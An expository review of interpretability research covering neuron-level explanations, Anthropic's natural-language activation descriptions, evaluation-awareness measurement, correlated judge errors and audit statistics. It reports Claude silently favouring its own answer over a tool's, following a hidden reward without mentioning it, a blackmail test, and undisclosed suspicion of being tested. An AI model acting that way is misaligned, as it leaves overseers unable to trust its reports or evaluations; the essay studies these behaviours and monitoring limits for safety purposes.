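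Other recent experiments suggest that ordinary neurons still do badly under stricter scoring. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), GPT-4o mini described 100 neurons from their strongest activations, then used each description to separate ten excerpts that activated the neuron from ten that did not. Neurons in a transformer designed to be sparse scored 0.866 on average, 43% higher than those in an ordinary transformer with the same prediction loss. The ordinary transformer's average was therefore about 0.61, compared with 0.5 for guessing. However, GPT-4o mini is a weak explainer by current standards, and the network was very different from Qwen3-32B.

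A high score also doesn't guarantee that a neuron responds to only one concept. *DUNE* (2026) describes a neuron in Gemma 3 270M that scored 0.93 although it responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. Another, which scored 0.64, responds to web styling and conversation. Neither pair seems to share an underlying concept, but these are hand-picked neurons from a very small model.

Better tools probably account for part of the rise from 1.7% to 90%, since an agent that can run experiments will find patterns that a single reading of five excerpts misses. Measuring how much they account for would require applying OpenAI's scoring to Qwen3-32B and Cammarata's audit to GPT-2 XL.

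The audit also needs a control for how readily the auditor settles on a single description. Researchers could combine the strongest excerpts from two unrelated neurons and measure how often the auditor still finds "one main job". If it did so for half of these mixtures, the 90% figure would mean much less. Without this control, the survey shows that an auditor can usually find a unifying description, but not that the neuron has a single function.

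### Objections and the companion paper

The essay drew strong praise and some sharp objections, which the same news summary paraphrases from MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch that leaves the real problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01% of how leading models work, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture.

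Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, because knowing what each neuron responds to is very different from knowing how millions of them together produce an answer. Cammarata accepts that some readers have taken his claims too far, and that we don't yet know how much combinations of neurons matter. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the matter. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying Goodfire or partnering with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

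Potts's complaint was fairer in October than it is now. In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which reports measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which divides the neurons in each MLP layer into groups called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. The paper has three main results.

- *Few neurons matter at a time.* Setting the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.
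- *Most neurons have few roles.* The researchers traced which components drive each neuron and which ones use its output, then grouped its activations by these connections. Most neurons had a single group, or one that mattered far more than the rest.
- *Descriptions predict activations.* Agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description. With the description, a judge model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Text written from the descriptions also activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

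Even with 95% accuracy, most of the passages the judge selects could be wrong, because strong activations are rare. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time both on passages that strongly activate it and on those that don't. Out of 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly select 95 of the 100 that strongly activate the neuron and wrongly select 4,995 others, so fewer than 2% of its selections would be right. Text that strongly activates a neuron is also much easier to distinguish from random text than from text on a similar subject.

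The simulation result is stronger because it measures an effect on the model. Removing a neuron raises the model's loss. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues replaced the neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description, which undid 73% of the increase that the best possible replacement could undo. The paper also includes random directions as a baseline, which is a suitable check on whether neurons are better units than arbitrary directions. Checking how much of the result depends on training would require a model with random weights.

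Tigges, Kowal and colleagues make a weaker claim than the essay's title suggests. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and their descriptions work best for strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3%.

### Replies from other researchers

The sparsity figure came from one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23. For each model, it measured how many neurons must be kept on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed on each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other dense families (those without mixture-of-experts layers), by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1. Larger models therefore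 need a smaller share of their neurons on each token, but explaining a single prediction still involves more neurons.

Goodfire's figure of 7.8% kept also leaves out a *shared expert* that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included it, the share kept under Goodfire's rule rose to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together instead of layer by layer reduced the share needed to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the model sorts tokens among experts. A neuron that receives mostly computer code will seem to specialise in code. These tests measure sparsity, not meaning, so they don't test the 90% figure, which inneratom-ai plans to examine in a separate labelling study.

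Another reply concerns the choice of text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that researchers originally studied networks from the inside partly to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour, including behaviour outside the training data. Descriptions that work well on ordinary text may not work on the unusual prompts that lead to such behaviour.

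Other results favour neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) notes that Arora and colleagues found subject–verb agreement circuits made of plain neurons that were about as small and faithful as circuits made of SAE features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs look unrelated, and the automated label for its activations doesn't mention "John".

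They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still add different concepts in different contexts, so this doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90%. The result does suggest that some of the polysemanticity that researchers saw came from looking only at inputs.

### Neurons in safety work

Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful in practice in a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They selected neurons in open models by what activates them and what they add to the output. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They worked about as well as trained methods for changing a model's behaviour. Comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original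 also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. These tests have known answers or measurable outcomes, so they are stronger evidence that neurons are useful than a count of interpretable neurons.

A more exhaustive survey, the unsigned website *Neuron Persona Library*, covers all 442,368 MLP neurons in Qwen3-8B. The model answered "Who are you?" twice for each neuron, once with the neuron's output pushed up and once with it pushed down. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies (3.9%), it said it was someone or something other than an AI. With one neuron pushed up, it answered, "I am a smallpox virus." The added vector was up to 1.25 times as long as a typical residual stream vector, so the replies show the effect of a very strong push, not what the neuron normally does. A random vector of the same length might also produce personas, and the survey would need to test this before the personas could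 be attributed to particular neurons. Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled all the replies, and no person has checked the labels.

### The Russian replies

During training, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages, such as Russian or Arabic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA on one conversation that ended with a reply in Russian. Its descriptions suggested that the model was already treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before it began to reply.

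The word "vodka" in the prompt doesn't seem to explain this, because the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". They then counted mentions of languages in the NLA's descriptions for five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. In each one, the descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply early and persistently, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. A general tendency to mention foreign languages wouldn't produce this pattern.

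The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. A model trained on such examples could learn to detect small signs of a user's "real" language. They searched the training data and found examples that matched.

The discovery is good evidence that the NLA pointed to something real, because the data existed independently of its descriptions and a search based on a wrong guess would probably have found nothing. It doesn't fully establish that the data caused the behaviour. Anthropic's announcement says it did, while the paper says only that the data corroborated the hypothesis. The direct test would be to train the model again without those examples.

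In another case, the researchers rigged a tool for running code so that it returned 492 for an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested Claude had worked out the answer in advance and relied on its own answer instead of the tool's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to an answer. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active before the tool ran, and they contributed more to Claude's answer than the feature for 92, the ending of the tool's result.

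The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the point where Claude gave its answer. The researchers therefore concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. That conclusion is their interpretation of the descriptions, and the attribution graph doesn't test it.

Case studies like these can't give a success rate, because researchers choose which ones to publish. An auditor would also want to know how many of the NLA's suggestions led to no finding, and how long those took to investigate.

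### Testing descriptions by editing them

In the earlier rhyme experiment, changing a rabbit to a mouse in the NLA's description altered Opus 4.6's rhyme about half the time, but only when the researchers added the resulting difference to the model's activation. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction didn't change the rhyme. The same replacement worked consistently in Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier work had located the planning. A failed edit is therefore weak evidence against a description, since the NLA may be reading the wrong layer for that plan.

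In a second editing test, the prompt asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. Claude usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the NLA's descriptions to present even numbers as penalised rather than rewarded, and added the resulting change to Claude's activation at a single token. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change, which served as the control.

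This is better evidence than the rhyme. In that case, the edited description contained the word "mouse", so the edit may simply have made "mouse" more likely. Here the researchers changed only words about reward, and the edit affected the choice of number. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the experiment didn't appear to replicate on the public version of the model.

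### Does the model suspect a test?

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves well because it has recognised them. Claude sometimes writes that it suspects a test, and Anthropic used NLAs to look for suspicions that it doesn't write down. For each conversation, the researchers ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from Claude's replies and counted the conversation as "aware" if a grader found a reference to testing in any of the 50 descriptions. By this measure, Anthropic reports awareness on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and in under 1% of ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

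These rates depend heavily on the rule. If each description has a probability $p$ of mentioning a test by mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that a conversation counts as aware is

$$1 - (1 - p)^{50}$$

That is about 5% when $p$ is 0.1% and about 39% when $p$ is 1%. The researchers compared the rates with those for ordinary work in Claude Code, where the measure flagged two of 50 conversations, both about designing tests. If roughly 5% is taken as the noise level, ten of 16 evaluations were above it, and in seven of those Claude never wrote that it suspected a test.

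Nobody can observe what the model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changed as expected. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise. Adding a vector associated with being tested raised it on all six evaluations tested, and subtracting the vector lowered it. This second check shows that the NLA can read that vector, but a description that mentions being tested could still be wrong about whether the model would have had that thought unaided. The comparison between evaluations and ordinary use has a similar weakness, because an NLA might recognise a benchmark's format from the activation even if the model draws no conclusion from it.

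The measure can also miss awareness. On a test of whether Claude would blackmail an engineer, it detected less awareness than Claude had openly expressed. It sampled only fifty tokens from a reply thousands of tokens long, and even descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention that suspicion. The researchers recommend using the measure only to compare conditions.

### How often the descriptions are false

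To measure confabulation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract and check each claim the NLA made about the text. Claims about themes were true more often than claims about specific details. Overall, a substantial share of the claims were false, and this share stayed roughly level during training while reconstruction improved.

The reconstructor is of little use for telling true claims from false ones. Deleting a true claim from a description worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one did, but the difference was too noisy to use for judging any single claim. The researchers also tested whether the descriptions contained a hidden code by paraphrasing them and translating them into French. Reconstruction accuracy fell only slightly, so the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

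All these checks concern claims about the input, which anyone can compare with the original text. An auditor mostly wants claims about the model's reasoning, such as "the model suspects a test". The error rate for those claims is unknown and could be higher or lower than for claims about the input. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes in the descriptions and tries to confirm findings by other methods before fully trusting them.

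### Anthropic's change of priorities

In an update on 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team was shifting away from trying to explain networks completely and would concentrate on safety work that can produce benefits within 18 months. The team has found complete explanations of a model's mechanisms difficult to reach, whereas translating activations into text is proving practical. Tools that do this are now the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

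Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. Goodfire's optimism about neurons therefore goes against the direction two of the largest teams have taken.

Anthropic's distinction between a useful monitor and a primary defence fits the evidence from the audit. Someone can investigate a false alarm from an NLA and dismiss it, which takes some time. But when the NLA misses a problem, as it did on the blackmail test, nobody knows to investigate unless another method catches it.

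## Checking very many explanations at once

Researchers can follow up one surprising description from an NLA with new experiments, as Anthropic did for the Russian replies, but they can't do this for every explanation an automated system writes. Cammarata proposes testing explanations of neurons with experiments "at agentic scale", and even a model as small as Qwen3-8B has hundreds of thousands of neurons. Most explanations will therefore get only automated checks, and many false ones will pass even a fairly good check.

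### What a pass is worth

Suppose a system writes 1,000 explanations, of which 700 are true, and a check passes 90% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones. It passes 630 true explanations and 90 false ones, so 87.5% of those that pass are true. In general, if π is the share of explanations that are true, and the check passes a share $s$ of the true ones and $f$ of the false ones, the share of true explanations among those that pass is

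$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose a second check has the same pass rates, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. It passes 567 of the 630 true explanations and 27 of the 90 false ones, so about 95% of the explanations that pass both checks are true. However, the two checks together reject 133 true explanations. If the second check makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, it passes all 720 explanations and the share that are true doesn't change.

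The share of passing explanations that are true depends heavily on the share that were true before checking. If an agent exploring an open question is right only 10% of the time, then 25% of its explanations that pass one check are true, as are 50% of those that pass two independent checks.

These figures also assume that each explanation gets one attempt. If an explainer can reword a false explanation ten times, and each version has an independent 30% chance of passing, at least one version will pass 97% of the time. The agent that reworded one explanation 45 times had far more attempts, so a pass is weak evidence without a record of the failures before it.

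### Judges that share mistakes

Real checks fall somewhere between independent and identical. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two judges accept the same false claim. If the judges accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, both accept a share

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

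If two judges each pass 30% of false explanations, the probability that both pass the same false explanation is 0.09 + 0.21ρ. The table applies this formula to the 1,000 explanations above, assuming the same correlation for mistakes about true explanations.

| Correlation between mistakes | Explanations that pass both checks | False ones among them | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 594 | 27 | 95.5% |
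| 0.26 | 627 | 43 | 93.1% |
| 0.36 | 639 | 50 | 92.2% |
| 1 | 720 | 90 | 87.5% |

The two middle correlations come from an experiment in which Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge the same true and false statements. They took each verdict either from the model's answer or from a probe on its activations. With one kind of probe, the correlation between two models' mistakes was 0.36 if the models came from the same family and 0.26 if they came from different families. But the share of false statements that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8% for the same family. With another kind of probe, the share was higher for different families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

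The judges' accuracy mattered more. In the example above, a second judge that passed only 15% of false explanations would raise the share of true ones to 95.0%, even with a correlation of 0.36. Switching to a judge from another family would raise it less.

More accurate judges may also share more of their remaining mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same developer agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even from different developers. When one model graded the others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer. This is a reason for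 caution about systems like Mechanist, in which one model both proposes and verifies hypotheses.

Adding more judges helps surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar{\phi}$ between their mistakes, the number of independent votes they are worth is about

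$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are worth only 2.2 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of them would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. Hard questions explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar figure for product labels, where 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth 2.6 independent votes. That panel still beat its best member, whereas Kohli's panel of nine barely did, if at all.

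These experiments tested ordinary claims and labels, so the correlations may differ for explanations of neural networks. But using a different kind of judge doesn't guarantee independence either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models such as Jev, which choose among fixed answers, and found that the language models also made nearly all of the errors that Jev made confidently.

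### Making checks more independent

Two checks are likely to make different mistakes if they use different evidence. The neuron in the earlier example is active only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". A second judge who reads the same excerpts will probably accept the label too, because none of the excerpts contains "2001". New text that includes "2001" would expose the error, whichever judge reads it. New text wouldn't help if both judges misunderstood the label in the same way, and testing whether the neuron affects the model's answer would still require an intervention.

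An intervention differs most from the earlier check because it measures what the model does instead of asking a judge whether a description fits. It can still repeat an earlier mistake if it uses the same narrow set of prompts or if the same judge interprets the result.

Researchers can measure how independent two checks are by running both on networks with known workings. If each check passes 30% of false explanations and the checks are independent, 9% of false explanations will pass both. If 20% pass both instead, the correlation between the checks is (0.20 − 0.09)/(0.30 × 0.70), or about 0.52.

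Some shared mistakes can be detected without knowing the correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave judges pairs of opposite statements, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same statement with "larger". A judge that accepts both must be wrong about one. Suppose two judges both accept the false statement in ten of 100 pairs, and in six of those they both accept the true one as well. The test reveals those six shared mistakes. In the other four, at least one judge rejects the true statement. If both reject it, the test can't distinguish their answers from correct ones. The more consistent a judge is, the fewer of its mistakes the test will catch.

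### What a random sample can establish

People can check a random sample of the explanations that pass. If a share $p$ of them are false, the chance that $n$ random ones are all true is

$$(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ = 1% and $n$ = 300, this is 0.049. So if a reviewer finds no errors in 300 random explanations, the error rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. In general, the limit is about $3/n$ regardless of the total number of explanations, which makes sampling practical at almost any scale.

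The 1% limit assumes that the reviewer notices every error. If the reviewer misses half of them, the limit rises to about 2%. Even a 1% limit would allow up to 160,000 false labels for the SAE with 16 million entries.

The bigger problem is that the average error rate can be low even when the labels are wrong in the few cases that matter most. Suppose ten of those 16 million entries are involved in deceiving users. The chance that a random sample of 300 includes even one of them is about 1 in 5,300. All ten could be wrongly labelled as harmless while the overall error rate was far below 1%.

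Reviewers could instead examine every entry whose label mentions deception. That helps with false alarms but misses entries wrongly labelled harmless. Selecting entries by their measured effect on risky behaviour would be better, though it only works for behaviour someone has thought to test. Tests can also easily miss rare triggers. To show with 95% confidence that a model misbehaves on fewer than one prompt in a million, someone would have to test about three million random prompts and find no failures.

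When each explanation comes with a statistical test, researchers can instead limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false findings among those they report. The usual method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one, at position $k$, that satisfies

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

where $q$ is the rate the researchers will accept. They then report the first $k$ findings. With p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.2 and 0.6 and $q$ = 0.05, the method reports three. A stricter rule that limits the chance of even one false finding to 5%, by requiring each p-value to be below 0.05/5, would report only the first. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) recommends the looser standard for screening and a stricter one for confirming a claim.

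*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applies a related method to SAE features and states that at most 10% of its 129 discoveries are false. The 10% limit applies to the average over many such studies, so more than 10% of this list could be false. A "discovery" in the paper is only a feature that is associated with the labels of some task, which doesn't show that the model uses the feature or that anyone has described it correctly.

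### Predictions made in advance

Another proposal is to record the prediction, and the result that would count as success, before looking at the data. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that a claim has clearly failed if it misses a pass mark set in advance, but that without one, researchers can quietly narrow the claim. Chen also wrote down the conclusions for three possible outcomes before extending a pilot study from 40 neurons to 400.

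Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) show how this works on a larger scale in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*. They studied mathematical solutions in which a language model writes one wrong plus or minus sign but does the rest correctly. They used 1,000 cases from five models to choose the layers to study, the intervention and the pass marks, and saved these choices in a dated record. They then tested their predictions once on 2,253 new cases. Of the 29 checks, 23 passed. They also reported the six that failed, and leaving these out would have made the theory look much better.

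Automated systems can make such records with little effort, but the record has to include every prediction. If a system registers 1,000 false predictions, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, about 50 will pass and could be reported as successes.

The prediction should also specify which models it covers. Trott compares a study of a few models to a survey of a few people, whose conclusion depends on which population those people represent. Nobody yet knows what a representative sample of language models would look like, since models differ in architecture, training data and starting weights. Researchers can still name a range, such as "Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters", and set aside some of those models until the prediction is final.

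Testing a handful of held-out models gives only limited assurance that a mechanism is general. If the mechanism appears in all of eight models chosen at random, up to 31% of the models in the range they were chosen from could still lack it, at 95% confidence. Results from one family of models are also weak evidence about other families. In *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), all four predictions registered for one grid of experiments held, but two of the four about publicly released Pythia and OLMo models failed.

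### Interventions as the ground truth

Barez proposes judging interpretations by what happens when someone acts on them. Suppose a doctor sees that a model gives too much weight to age when it advises against surgery. An interpretability system then changes the components it identifies as responsible. On this view, if the change fixes the problem, the system found the right components. Barez also counts it in an explanation's favour if it helps an expert notice an error they would otherwise have missed.

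Barez lists four tests to run after each change.

- Does the model still give too much weight to age on other patients?
- Has it become worse at anything else?
- Has the same bias returned in another form, for instance through date of birth?
- Do the model's explanations still match its behaviour?

The type of failure should help locate the mistake. If the bias remains, the system may have missed some of the components. If other abilities suffer, it may have misunderstood what the components do. Barez also suggests introducing side effects on purpose to see whether the tests detect them.

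This has a big advantage at scale, because a program can often measure the outcome without asking a judge whether the explanation sounds right. But a successful change is weaker evidence than Barez suggests. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. With a standard intervention, changing these heads made the model more truthful, and changing random heads did much less. But when they trained the change to work as well as possible, 16 random heads did about as well as the chosen ones, and both were about as effective as fine-tuning that wasn't restricted to particular heads. Of 24 random heads tested one at a time, five were each enough on their own. A powerful enough edit can apparently produce the behaviour from many places, so its success doesn't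 show where the behaviour normally comes from.

Agarwal and colleagues' results show that a failed intervention can also mislead. In all five models they studied, the late layers determined the sign the model wrote. Subtracting one direction from the residual stream corrected 13 of 14 new errors in which Llama 3.3 70B had wrongly written a minus in a calculus problem. The same method changed almost nothing in Phi-4, where about 15 layers contribute to the sign. The late layers were still the right location, but one small edit there was not enough to change the model.

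The Llama result also shows why Barez's second test matters. The edit broke correct answers that contained a minus and left all 72 correct answers with a plus unchanged, so it was pushing the model away from minus signs rather than towards right answers.

The outcome of an intervention is good evidence of what that intervention does, but only sometimes of the mechanism. The evidence about the mechanism is stronger if equally powerful changes elsewhere don't have the same effect, as Agarwal and colleagues found with random directions and other layers, and if the explanation correctly predicts what the change will break.

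### Progress that a program can verify

The earlier proposal to search automatically for better interpretability methods depends on tasks whose answers a program can check. One such task is to predict how well a model would perform with the best possible prompt. Another is to predict which new training examples would improve the model most. Finding the true answers takes a lot of computing, but researchers only have to find them once and can then use them to score any number of methods. A new method gets credit only if it beats approaches that don't look inside the model, after accounting for how much computing each uses.

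Under this argument, judge models should not do the scoring, because a search that tries thousands of methods against a judge would sooner or later find some that exploit the judge's biases, much as an explainer with enough attempts gets a false explanation accepted. If this is right, researchers can safely automate interpretability only where they can verify progress automatically. They shouldn't assume automation is safe for questions such as what it would mean for an AI to accept correction, where nobody can write down a measure of success in advance.

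Some of the most important safety questions have no known answers to check against, too. For example, nobody knows which deployed models, if any, are secretly working towards a long-term goal, and methods that do well on short, checkable tasks may not work on that question. An explainer might also have an incentive to mislead the people who rely on it.

### Which checks for which use

The checks an explanation needs depend on what people will do with it. Each use below also requires the checks listed before it.

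To suggest hypotheses for further study:

1. Compare the explanation's score with the best rule that ignores the explanation, and with scores on an untrained network.
2. Have people check a random sample of the explanations that pass, and report the error rate. Even a fairly high one is acceptable if the next experiment is cheap.

To support a scientific claim:

3. Record the prediction, the pass mark, the number of attempts and the range of models before looking at the test data.
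4. Intervene on the model, compare the result with equally strong changes elsewhere, and test at least one rival explanation.
5. Repeat the test on new text, with other reasonable settings and on held-out models.
6. Have someone else rerun the code.

To help clear a model for release:

7. Plant problems like the feared ones in copies of the model, using several training methods, and measure how many the whole audit finds. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden objective. If the audit finds 15% of them, about the best rate with an NLA in the earlier test, and raises no false alarms, a clean result lowers the chance of a hidden objective only from 10% to 8.6%. An audit that found 95% would lower it to about 0.6%.
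8. Examine every finding that could involve serious harm, instead of a sample, and confirm it with a method that uses different evidence and a different judge.
9. Test the model's behaviour separately, and don't let an explanation that sounds reassuring outweigh a bad result.
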